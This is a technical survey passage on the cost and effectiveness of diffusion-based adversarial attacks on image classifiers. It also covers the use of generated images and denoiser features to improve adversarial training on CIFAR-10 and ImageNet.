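Denoising takes most of the computation in attacks such as DiffAttack, so denoising less would speed them up. An attacker can use a sampler that needs fewer steps, or at least limit the attack to a few of them. Another approach is to train a generator on images that have already been attacked, so that sampling needs no attack.

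### Attacking only part of the sampling run

TAIGen, the attack by Roy and colleagues, perturbs the image during only 3 to 20 denoising steps. It starts from a photograph with noise added and attacks around the "mixing step", when the noise begins to take the shape of a particular picture. To find this step, they treat the noisy image as a vector and track its Euclidean length. For pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels when $\sigma = 1$. The mixing step is where this length shifts by about 4, or roughly 1%.

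At each attacked step, TAIGen runs MI-FGSM on the partly denoised image, for 20 iterations in the ImageNet setting. It then blends the result with the image from before the attack. The denoiser's attention map controls the blend in the red channel, and a map of the regions that matter to the classifier controls it in the green and blue channels.

The "3 to 20 steps" include only the attacked steps. The printed algorithm still runs the whole sampler, which has 100 steps on ImageNet, and adds a second denoiser pass at each of the roughly 20 attacked steps. That makes about 120 denoiser passes and 400 classifier gradients per image. The algorithm saves memory because it doesn't backpropagate through the denoiser, but it still needs 40 times as many classifier gradients as ten-step PGD.

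On an Nvidia V100, TAIGen took 12 seconds per image, or 6.6 seconds with early stopping. The paper's claim of a tenfold speed-up relies on the ACA timing copied from elsewhere. At these speeds, attacking every ImageNet training image once would take about 178 GPU-days, or 98 with early stopping. The classifier may account for much of this time. At 0.02 seconds per gradient, the rate in Chen and colleagues' tests, 400 gradients would take 8 seconds. Those tests used a different card and classifier, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a faster denoiser alone would not make TAIGen fast.

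Early stopping predicts the finished image at every denoising step and ends the run as soon as the classifier mislabels that prediction. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4/255, this raised the success rate against one classifier from 35.3% to 65.4%. Roy and colleagues think it helps because less high-frequency noise builds up in the image. Another likely reason is that the skipped steps can't remove the perturbation. Roy and colleagues also found that a diffusion-based purifier cleans the early-stopped images more easily.

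The drawback of attacking fewer steps is clearest in a test by Roy and colleagues on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution photographs of faces. The classifier had to tell men from women. The researchers varied which steps they attacked, with step numbers decreasing towards the finished picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close the output is to the original photograph, and a higher value means a closer match.

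| Attacked steps | Limit on the perturbation | Success rate | FID | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.09 | 32.2 |
| 27 to 22 | 4/255 | 99.7% | 0.62 | 28.4 |
| 21 to 17 | 4/255 | 99.6% | 0.55 | 29.2 |
| 20 to 18 | 4/255 | 77.8% | 0.20 | 30.8 |
| 19 only | 8/255 | 37.8% | 0.15 | 31.5 |

Going from five attacked steps to three cuts FID by almost two thirds but lowers the success rate by 22 percentage points. Attacking step 19 alone gives the cleanest pictures but fails more often than it succeeds, even with twice the perturbation limit. These FIDs are on a much lower scale than others in the literature, so they are useful only for comparing rows of this table. The task was also easy for the attacker, because with two classes any sufficiently large error gives the wrong answer. With a thousand classes, Roy and colleagues used about 20 attacked steps instead of three.

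The perturbation limit doesn't keep the finished picture close to the original. A PSNR of 32.2 dB corresponds to a typical difference of

$$\frac{255}{10^{32.2/20}} \approx 6.3$$

brightness levels per pixel. So noising and denoising a face changes it by more than 4 levels before any attack. With steps 27 to 22 attacked, the difference rises to about 9.7 levels. A trainer who uses TAIGen therefore loses the guarantee that the label still holds.

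TAIGen is also weak against the model whose gradients it uses. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet 68.8% of the time and GoogLeNet 50.0%, while PGD and AutoAttack reached 100% on both. Its best white-box result was 94.8%, against VGG. Against an adversarially trained WideResNet, it succeeded only 54.1% of the time, and that classifier already gets nearly a third of unmodified images wrong.

TAIGen does better on classifiers that weren't used to generate the examples. Examples made with ResNet fooled EfficientNet 62.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% for PGD examples. Roy and colleagues designed TAIGen for these transfer attacks and acknowledge that it is weaker in the white-box setting. In adversarial training, TAIGen would therefore take more computation than PGD and produce weaker examples.

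### Samplers that take larger steps

Using fewer denoising steps reduces computation more directly, but it soon damages the image. Chen and colleagues tried several settings for DiffAttack's sampler and chose 20 steps. With 10 steps, the image quality was so poor and the structure had changed so completely that they left the results out of their comparison.

This test makes the steps larger but also adds more noise. DiffAttack adds noise to the photograph for five steps, and Chen and colleagues kept that number fixed when they shortened the schedule. Five steps out of 20 take the photograph a quarter of the way to pure noise, while five out of ten take it halfway. Much of the damage may therefore come from the extra noise rather than the larger steps. When Chen and colleagues used ten noising steps with the 20-step sampler, which also goes halfway, FID rose to 97.9. The shorter schedule also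 wouldn't reduce the number of denoiser passes, because each round of the attack still denoises for five steps. A fairer test would use two or three noising steps out of ten, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

Better numerical methods allow larger steps at the same quality. If no fresh noise is added during sampling, the path from noise to image follows a differential equation, and a solver approximates that curved path with a series of short moves. DDIM is a first-order solver, which holds the denoiser's prediction constant during each step. The error in a step of size $h$ is then proportional to $h^2$, and a run needs about $1/h$ steps, so the total error is proportional to $h$. A second-order solver also estimates how the prediction is changing, which makes the total error proportional to $h^2$, much smaller when the steps are small. DPM-Solver++, a widely used second-order method,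 gets this estimate by comparing the current prediction with the previous one, so it needs no additional denoiser pass.

*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this solver in an attack that needs only 10 to 20 steps. The paper reports that the attack was on average 12 times faster than the leading attacks, with similar success rates. If the same speedup applied to ACA, it would take about 10 seconds per image instead of 125, which is still about 50 times as long as MI-FGSM takes on a single image.

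The attack first finds the sequence of noise values that reproduces the photograph and has a multimodal language model write a detailed caption for the photograph. Neither result depends on the classifier, so a trainer could compute both once and reuse them in every epoch. The rest of the attack would still have to run again in each epoch. Each round of it denoises to a finished picture and then computes the gradient with respect to the starting noise. Guidance requires two passes per step, so ten rounds would take 200 to 400 forward passes, plus the backward passes.

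### Distilling the sampler into one to four steps

Solvers can't get down to a single step, because an ordinary diffusion model doesn't predict a single picture from pure noise. The reason is easiest to see in flow matching, the variant behind recent image generators such as FLUX. It mixes image and noise in a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the average direction from image to noise:

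$$v(x_t, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon - x_0 \mid x_t\big]$$

At $t=1$ the input is pure noise, which carries no information about $x_0$. The best prediction is then $\epsilon - \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all images that fit the prompt. A single step from $t=1$ to $t=0$ therefore gives $\epsilon - (\epsilon - \bar{x}) = \bar{x}$, which is the same blurred average for any starting noise.

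Distillation gets around this by training a second network, the student, to do in a few passes what the original model, the teacher, does in many. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes several versions, including progressive distillation, in which the student learns to do two of the teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for a new student, and the number of steps halves again. Eight rounds reduce 1,024 steps to four.

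A consistency model learns a function $f(x_t, t)$ that takes any point on a path from noise to image and returns the image at its end. Every point on the same path must therefore give the same answer:

$$f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s)$$

One pass is enough to produce an image, but two to four usually produce a better one. Distribution matching distillation trains the student so that its images, taken as a whole, are distributed like the teacher's, without following individual paths. Training requires an extra diffusion model that is updated as the student's output changes.

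In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones and so pushes the student towards sharp pictures. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the student and the discriminator, as in a GAN, not to adversarial examples.) The discriminator was essential in their single-step tests, where FID was 315.6 without it and 20.6 with both training signals. With four steps, people preferred the student's pictures to those of its teacher, SDXL. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) found the same need for video, where consistency distillation alone gave very blurry results in one step but was a good starting point for training with a discriminator.

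Image quality is no longer a strong objection to four-step models. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distilled FLUX.1-dev into a four-pass student that beat the 50-pass teacher on GenEval and DPG-Bench, two tests of how well images match their prompts. During training, the student takes one large step, the teacher predicts the direction at random points along it, and the loss pulls the student's direction towards those predictions. The method also worked for video and 3D shapes, with models of up to 33 billion parameters.

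Zhou, Gu and Wang (2025), in *Few-Step Diffusion via Score identity Distillation*, report that one-step students can match or surpass their teachers when they generate images without a prompt or from a class label. For generating 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images from text, however, they think one step may not be enough and several are often needed to remove artefacts. Most adversarial training uses small images with class labels, which is the easier case.

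Diversity is the greater concern for training data. Zhang and colleagues list low diversity among the common problems of distribution matching distillation, which they regard as the central method in the field. Zhou and colleagues report that the student that follows prompts most closely is often not the one with the lowest FID, because strong guidance during distillation improves the match with the text but narrows the range of images. GenEval and DPG-Bench don't measure variety, so good scores on them don't show that a student's images are diverse. A narrow range of examples is also a suspected cause of catastrophic overfitting.

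### Guidance with almost no steps to guide

In theory, distillation would solve the computation problem. With a four-step student that has built-in class guidance, one AdvDiff run on ImageNet would take four denoiser passes instead of 400, and about five classifier gradients instead of 201. Even with a large denoiser, the total computation would be close to that of PGD.

The procedure probably wouldn't work, though, because it depends on small corrections. AdvDiff approximates the logarithm of the classifier's output as linear over each correction, and the leading error in that approximation grows with the square of the correction's size. Pushing the image equally far in four steps instead of 200 requires corrections 50 times as large. The error per step is then 2,500 times as large, and the total over a fiftieth as many steps is about 50 times as large. The first of the four corrections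 would also act on an image that is nearly all noise, where an ordinary classifier's gradient is little use. And a one-step generator has no half-finished image to correct.

Distillation also usually trains a single strength of class guidance into the model's weights, whereas an attacker can set it freely in an ordinary model. The video model mentioned above, for example, was distilled from its teacher at a constant guidance scale of 7.5. An attacker who pushes harder towards a wrong answer then can't strengthen the guidance to help keep the image in its intended class, so a larger share of the images could be mislabelled.

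In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) studied how to stop image generators from producing unsafe pictures. They found that models with one to four steps were more brittle than their teachers, in that a slight change to the noisy image or the weights could drastically change the next update. This might make it easier to find a picture that fools a classifier, but it would also make the result of a correction harder to predict, and a picture that changes drastically may no longer show the right class.

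The better option is probably to give up step-by-step guidance and search over the input instead. With a one-pass generator $G$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{z}\; L\big(\theta,\; G(z, y),\; y\big)$$

where $z$ is the starting noise and $y$ the intended class. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the generator and one classifier gradient. Ten rounds would take ten of each, compared with DiffAttack's 325 forward passes, 300 backward passes and 30 gradients. Memory would shrink too, because only one step's activations have to be stored. This is the same search that Song and colleagues and Poursaeed and colleagues ran with GANs, now with a generator that makes better pictures.

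No published attack on image classifiers seems to use a distilled model of one to four steps in this way. The closest work has other aims. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) proposes a defence that searches over the input of a consistency model to find a clean image that matches an attacked one. It uses a consistency model because such models produce a reasonably good image in one pass, which makes repeated optimisation practical.

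Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, come closer still, since they use a classifier's gradients to change its decision. Their method makes counterfactual explanations, which are edited pictures that show what would have to be different for a classifier to change its answer. To explain why a face counts as "not smiling", it produces the same face with a smile. It works as follows:

1. Add a fixed amount of noise to the photograph.
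2. Predict a clean picture from it in one pass with Pixel Mean Flow, a generator trained for that purpose.
3. Compute the classifier's gradient on the clean picture and send it back through the generator to the noisy image.
4. Adjust the noisy image only in the region that matters to the decision.
5. Repeat from step 2 at the same noise level, and stop as soon as the classifier is confident enough in the new answer.

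The noise level never changes, so there is no sampling run to guide. The classifier also receives a clean image in every round, which gives a more reliable gradient than a half-denoised image. Zeng and colleagues generated 1,000 explanations of 128 by 128 pixels in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each, about three times as fast as the best earlier method and with an eighth of the computation. At that rate, a set the size of ImageNet would take under six GPU-days, although ImageNet photographs normally have about three times as many pixels. Classifier-guided editing with a generative model can therefore be nearly as fast as an unbatched gradient attack.

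The edited pictures would make bad adversarial examples because the edits are meant to change the correct label. A face edited to smile, for example, should be labeled "smiling". An attack would have to change the classifier's answer without changing the correct label. Searching for such edits would take about the same computation, but nobody appears to have tested whether a one-pass generator would preserve the correct label during that search.

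Other attacks skip the sampler without using a distilled model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) replaces the denoising run with a one-step estimate of the finished picture, as some earlier explanation methods did. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary diffusion models produce lower-quality one-step estimates, and an attack may exploit errors that a full denoising run would remove.

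*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) goes further and uses only the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses images. It encodes a photograph, alters the compressed version to raise a classifier's loss, and decodes the result, while trying to keep the pixel changes within a set limit. The changes are smoother than those of a pixel attack and transfer well to other classifiers. But like Diff-PGD, the attack can only alter existing photographs.

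### Generators trained to attack

Attackers can also search for the classifier's weaknesses while training the generator. A GAN attack generator is a network that takes in a photograph and returns a perturbed copy. During training, it learns from the classifier's gradients which changes cause errors. Afterwards, it generates each adversarial example in a single pass, without using the classifier's gradients.

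Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with several of these generators, using VGG-19 as the target and limiting the generators to changes of 10 brightness levels per pixel:

| Attack | Accuracy of VGG-19 | Average accuracy of other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, same perturbation for every image | 12.4% | 71.2% | 100.6 |
| GAP, separate perturbation for each image | 9.5% | 71.8% | 108.0 |
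| CDA | 0.2% | 58.8% | 131.8 |
| BIA | 1.8% | 55.7% | 200.3 |
| DiffAttack | 2.7% | 38.2% | 63.9 |

CDA and BIA were slightly stronger than DiffAttack against VGG-19 itself, the comparison that matters for adversarial training. All the generators made much worse images than DiffAttack and were weaker against other classifiers. They were also less dependable. With ResNet-50 as the target, its accuracy was 35.6% and 42.9% under two versions of GAP, 15.4% under a fourth generator, TSAA, and 3.7% under DiffAttack. Chen and colleagues trained the GAP generators themselves because no trained weights were available, so the original developers might have got better results.

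Chen and colleagues measured a time of 0.01 seconds per image for BIA. At that rate, perturbing all of ImageNet would take less than four GPU-hours, compared with about 71 for MI-FGSM run on single images. But each generator learns the weaknesses of a particular classifier. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) trained separate generators for LeNet-5 and ResNet-50, even though its method uses only a classifier's predicted labels and not its gradients. In adversarial training, the classifier keeps changing, and after a few thousand updates it is in effect a new target.

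A trainer could update the generator and the classifier once each per batch. The generator's update would need a forward and a backward pass through both networks, so training might take little more computation than single-step adversarial training. The examples might not be strong enough, however, because PGD searches separately for each image, while a generator has to produce a damaging change for any image in one pass, using what it learned from earlier versions of the classifier. If the generator produced only a narrow set of perturbations, the classifier could learn to resist those alone, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

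### Training a diffusion model on attacked images

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, applied the same idea to diffusion models. They trained a model only on adversarial images instead of steering a normal model towards them. Their three-stage experiment used MNIST and a small convolutional classifier with 99.0% accuracy on the test digits.

They first attacked all 60,000 training digits with a version of PGD that limits the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. The limit was 2, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is about 0.07 per pixel, or 18 brightness levels. The attack succeeded on 86.5% of the digits, producing 51,918 adversarial images.

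Next, they trained a diffusion model on these images with the original labels. An attacked 3 that the classifier classifies as an 8 is still labeled 3, so prompting the diffusion model for a 3 should produce an image that looks like a 3 and fools the classifier.

Finally, they sampled 100 images of each digit without using the classifier. The classifier gave 93.6% of these images, including every 9, a label other than the requested digit. When a control diffusion model was trained on the unmodified digits, the classifier labeled 99.5% of its images as the requested digit. The errors therefore came from the attacked training data, not from poor image generation.

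This approach avoids the conflict between attacking and denoising. Every training image contained a perturbation, so the diffusion model learned to produce perturbations instead of removing them. The classifier also made similar mistakes on the generated images and the PGD images. For each digit, Beerens and colleagues compared how often it chose each wrong label on the two sets, and the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, although the diffusion model never saw the wrong labels. The generated images were somewhat less effective, fooling the classifier 93.6% of the time, while the PGD images used for training had all fooled it.

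Beerens and colleagues also trained generators on datasets in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images were attacked. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in line with the share of attacked images. They treat this mainly as a security risk, because someone who slips attacked images into a training set could make a generator produce misleading images. But someone doing adversarial training could also use it to adjust how many generated images are adversarial, by changing the share of attacked images in the generator's training set.

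Sampling needs no classifier gradients, but it takes as many denoiser passes as sampling from any other diffusion model of the same design. The computation saved therefore depends on which attack it replaces. Compared with DiffAttack, most of the saving comes from not repeating the sampling run 30 times.

The method also suits distillation, because it has no guidance for distillation to disrupt. A four-step student of such a model could generate adversarial images in four passes. Beerens and colleagues didn't try this, and it might fail, because a student that blurs fine detail would also blur the perturbations.

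This method saves computation during sampling but requires more beforehand, to attack the training images and train the diffusion model. Beerens and colleagues allowed PGD up to 1,000 iterations per digit to collect as many successful attacks as possible. For 60,000 digits, that is at most 60 million classifier gradients, as many as the attacks use in 100 epochs of ordinary ten-step PGD training. A shorter attack would probably have found most of the examples. The paper doesn't report how long it then took to train the diffusion model.

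Preparing the generator would add little computation if it happened only once, but the classifier changes during training. The generator has learned the weaknesses of one version of the classifier, so even newly sampled digits become outdated as the classifier trains. AdvDiff adapts to new weights automatically because it uses a gradient from the current classifier at every guided step. To update this generator, the trainer has to attack the training images again, retrain or fine-tune the diffusion model on the results, and then sample from it.

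If $C_a$ is the cost of attacking the training images, $C_t$ the cost of training the generator on them and $c_s$ the cost of sampling one image, then each of the $M$ images sampled before the next retraining costs

$$c = c_s + \frac{C_a + C_t}{M}.$$

If the trainer renews the generator every epoch and samples one image per training image, $C_a/M$ is the computation needed for one PGD example, and the other two terms add to it. The trainer then already has a full set of fresh PGD examples and could train on them directly, as in ordinary adversarial training. The generator can save computation only if the trainer reuses it for several epochs, with increasingly stale examples, or attacks only a small part of the data each time and uses the generator for the rest.

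Beerens and colleagues suggest that their images could strengthen adversarial training, especially where some classes have few examples, as in medical data. They didn't test this by training a classifier on the images, and they left open whether the images would fool other classifiers. They used nearly 52,000 attacked images to train the generator. It is unknown how many would be needed to update an existing generator, and the amount of computation this approach could save depends largely on that number.

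## Sampling ordinary images in advance and attacking them with PGD

Diffusion models have improved adversarial training mostly through ordinary generated images. A developer samples these images before training starts and attacks them with PGD at every update.

### Images that never go stale

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training images, or download one.
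2. Sample a large set of images and label them. A class-conditional model generates each image for a given label. With an unconditional model, an ordinary classifier has to assign the labels.
3. Fill every training batch with a fixed mix of real and generated images.
4. Run PGD on the whole batch against the current weights, then update the weights.

With $\rho$ for the share of real images, training minimises

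$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] + (1-\rho)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The weights $\theta$ affect the search for $\delta$ but not the distribution of the generated images, so the same images can be reused as $\theta$ changes. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used an objective of this form and sampled their images beforehand to save time. They also put the images online, so other groups can train different classifiers on them without repeating the sampling.

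Gowal and colleagues also worked out when the method should succeed. The classifier that assigns the labels must be accurate, and the generator must cover the range of real images while rarely producing ones that fool this classifier, because those would enter the training set with wrong labels. Random sampling seldom produces such images, whereas a diffusion attack is designed to produce them. In practice, the method still works with fairly poor labels. When the labelling classifier was only 74.5% accurate, the final model still reached 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the same network trained without generated images.

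Robust accuracies in this section are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, unless stated otherwise. (Gowal and colleagues added one more attack, which hardly changed the results.)

### The first results

In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 65.9% when trained on extra photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, but only 57.1% without them. That dataset is no longer available because it contained offensive pictures. Generated images seemed a poor substitute, since classifiers trained on them had usually done worse than those trained on real photographs.

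Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied robust overfitting in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall partway through adversarial training while it keeps rising on the training images. Adding 500,000 real photographs removed this effect. Images from a DDPM trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set also helped, raising robust accuracy to 63.6%, or to 64.2% when combined with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

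Later that year, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1% with 100 million DDPM images, slightly more than the 2020 record with extra photographs. They also compared generators by training the same classifier on one million images from each:

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 58.2% |
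| DDPM | 3.2 | 60.7% |

The Gaussian images are little more than coloured blurs, but training on them still helped slightly. Although StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the DDPM, training on its images gave a less robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the DDPM covers the range of real images better, based on which real images lie closest to the generated ones. The DDPM is much slower than StyleGAN2, but it was still a reasonable choice because sampling happens only once.

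### A better diffusion model

Wang and colleagues tested whether two years of progress in diffusion models would make classifiers more robust. They replaced the DDPM with the 20-step EDM and kept almost the same training procedure. Without class labels, EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97, compared with 3.17 for the DDPM, but Wang and colleagues could not tell the two models' images apart by eye.

To build their one-million-image set, they sampled five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier labeled most confidently. For larger CIFAR-10 sets, they kept every sampled image. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, so it took as long as it would have without generated images. Between 10,000 and 15,000 of those images were real, and the rest were generated.

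Their best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 70.69%, 4.58 percentage points above the previous record without extra photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best result was 42.67%, an improvement of 8.03 points. Both classifiers were WideResNets with 267 million weights, trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million generated images. Accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images also rose, from 88.7% to 93.3%.

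Scale accounted for only part of the gain. A smaller WideResNet with 36 million weights reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, close to the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues got from the same network with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs.

The results on Tiny ImageNet depended heavily on the generator's training data. Robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4% with an EDM trained only on Tiny ImageNet, and to 31.3% with one trained on the full ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator was trained on many photographs that weren't in the classifier's training set, and much of that gain probably comes from the extra real data. This doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 training images.

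### The number of images

Wang and colleagues varied the size of the generated set while training the smaller WideResNet for 400 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point of the run, which they chose with held-out images, and at the end:

| Generated images | Best point | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
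| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowered the network's robust test accuracy by nine points. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated this drop, and another 49.5 million raised robust accuracy by less than two points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the run must also matter. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs use at most 14 million, so the run left most of the 50 million images unused. In separate runs with 20 million images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. A large set therefore helps mainly by allowing longer training without overfitting, and longer training takes more computation.

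### Image quality and denoising steps

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on speed and benefit by varying the number of denoising steps. They sampled a new set of images at each setting and trained the same small WideResNet on one million images from each set. The times are for sampling five million images on four Nvidia A100 cards.

| Denoising steps | Hours | FID | Robust accuracy |
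|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 35.54 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.48 | 62.8% |
| 15 | 8.1 | 1.85 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.82 | 63.4% |
| 30 | 16.5 | 1.86 | 63.3% |
| 40 | 22.0 | 1.88 | 63.0% |

Increasing the number of sampling steps from five to ten takes less than three extra hours and raises robust accuracy by five points. Increasing it to 20 takes another five and a half hours and adds only half a point. That is still more than we would expect from chance, since five repeated runs with 20 steps had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Beyond 20 steps, FID and robust accuracy both get slightly worse. Although the five-step images had a very poor FID, a classifier trained with them was still about three points more robust than one trained without generated images.

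A better sampler can improve robust accuracy without taking longer. Wang and colleagues compared DDIM with the EDM solver on an older diffusion model, at nearly equal sampling times. Switching from DDIM to the EDM solver and its noise schedule lowered FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy from 60.5% to 61.5%.

Within one family of diffusion models, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy, but the comparison between StyleGAN2 and the DDPM suggests that FID shouldn't be relied on across different kinds of generator. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also questions whether the method works mainly because of image quality. It found that a classifier trained with generated images needed 11 directions in its internal features to keep 99% of its accuracy, while one trained without them needed 14. One possible reason is that generated images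 are easier to classify than real ones. This is suggestive at best, and it doesn't explain why the five-step images did so much worse.

### What the sampling costs

EDM's solver evaluates the denoiser about twice per step, so 20 steps take about 40 passes. For the largest set, the total is

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times 2 = 2\ \text{billion denoiser passes.}$$

Sampling 50 million images in advance is feasible because they are only 32 by 32 pixels and can be generated in large batches. Five million images took 10.9 hours on four GPUs, or about 44 GPU-hours. At that rate, 50 million would take 437 GPU-hours, or 18 GPU-days. Training the large WideResNet took 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100s, or about 2,650 GPU-hours for 2,000 epochs. Sampling therefore takes about a sixth as many GPU-hours as training.

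Sampling takes a larger share of the compute when the classifier is small. The 400-epoch run with one million images would take about 92 GPU-hours, and sampling the five million candidates takes 44. Anyone who downloads an existing set can skip the sampling. Neither estimate includes training the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues did not need to train one for CIFAR-10 because a trained EDM was available.

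A diffusion attack in the inner loop would take far longer, even with this fast sampler. The 2,000-epoch run trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. If an attack ran the 40-pass sampler for 30 rounds per image, as many as DiffAttack uses, the full run would need 120 billion forward passes and about as many backward passes. At the measured sampling speed, and assuming backward passes are as fast as forward ones, that would take roughly 52,000 GPU-hours, or 20 times as long as the actual training run.

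When ordinary images are sampled in advance, PGD still accounts for most of the training computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation per image in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The ten PGD steps take about as much as 20 forward passes through the classifier, and one more pass gives the prediction for the unmodified image. The weight update adds the equivalent of six passes, because the loss compares the attacked image with the original. The total is 27, nine times the three in ordinary training.

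### Scaling laws and a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and computation could take this method. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, and each classifier saw almost every image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which with their constants reads

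$$L \approx \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A larger classifier shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The last term is a floor that only better images can lower.

With 316 million weights and 500 million images at an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. Ten times as many images would cut the middle term by 41%, to about 0.04, which hardly changes the total. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. By that line, accuracy would be about 73% in this example, 84% with unlimited weights and images of the same quality, and about 90% with perfect images, which have an FID of zero. The last two figures extrapolate far beyond anything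 the researchers trained, but two fits with different formulas gave similar floors for the loss.

The formula also implied that the record classifier of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59%. Their best classifier reached 73.71%. They trained it on 500 million generated samples, drawn from three sets of 100 million images each, plus one real image for every seven generated ones. Another classifier, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%.

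These computation figures cover the training loop but not sampling. Sampling 300 million images would take about 2,600 GPU-hours at the speed Wang and colleagues measured, although two of the three image sets came from other generators.

To find out why robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked images. By the study's criteria, 727 of them no longer showed the labelled class clearly enough. Some were ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. If people could correctly label every image that the classifier got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

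The sample was only three people from one research team, but the finding weakens one of PGD's main advantages over diffusion attacks. A budget of 8/255 is supposed to guarantee that the original label stays correct. On a very robust classifier, that guarantee apparently fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, because the attack has to change what the picture shows to succeed. Bartoldson and colleagues saw early signs of the same problem in attacks made during training, so PGD training may include some wrong labels too.

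Even this method's ceiling, human-level robustness, is out of practical reach. The best classifier took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching humans would take about $10^{30}$, or 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs.

### Learning from the denoiser's internal features

A diffusion model can help the classifier in a way that requires no sampling at all. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses the activations inside the denoiser, which has to recognise what a picture contains in order to remove noise from it. During training, the method adds a little noise to each image and runs it through the first part of a frozen denoiser. A small extra network, $g$, translates the classifier's features of the attacked image into the same form, and training rewards similarity between the two:

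$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; r(x_t)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, $h$ gives the classifier's features, $r$ gives the denoiser's features of the slightly noisy image $x_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. The developer discards $g$ and the denoiser after training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

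PGD already takes so much computation that the extra pass adds little to training time. Training took about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 13% longer on ImageNet, and used 1 GB and 3 GB more memory per card, respectively. Because the features don't depend on the classifier either, a developer could compute and store them along with the images.

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the method raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. Its effect is smaller when the classifier already trains on many generated images. With 20 million, the small WideResNet improved from 67.3% to 67.9%, and with 50 million, a vision transformer improved from 71.3% to 72.0%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.6 and 0.9 points.

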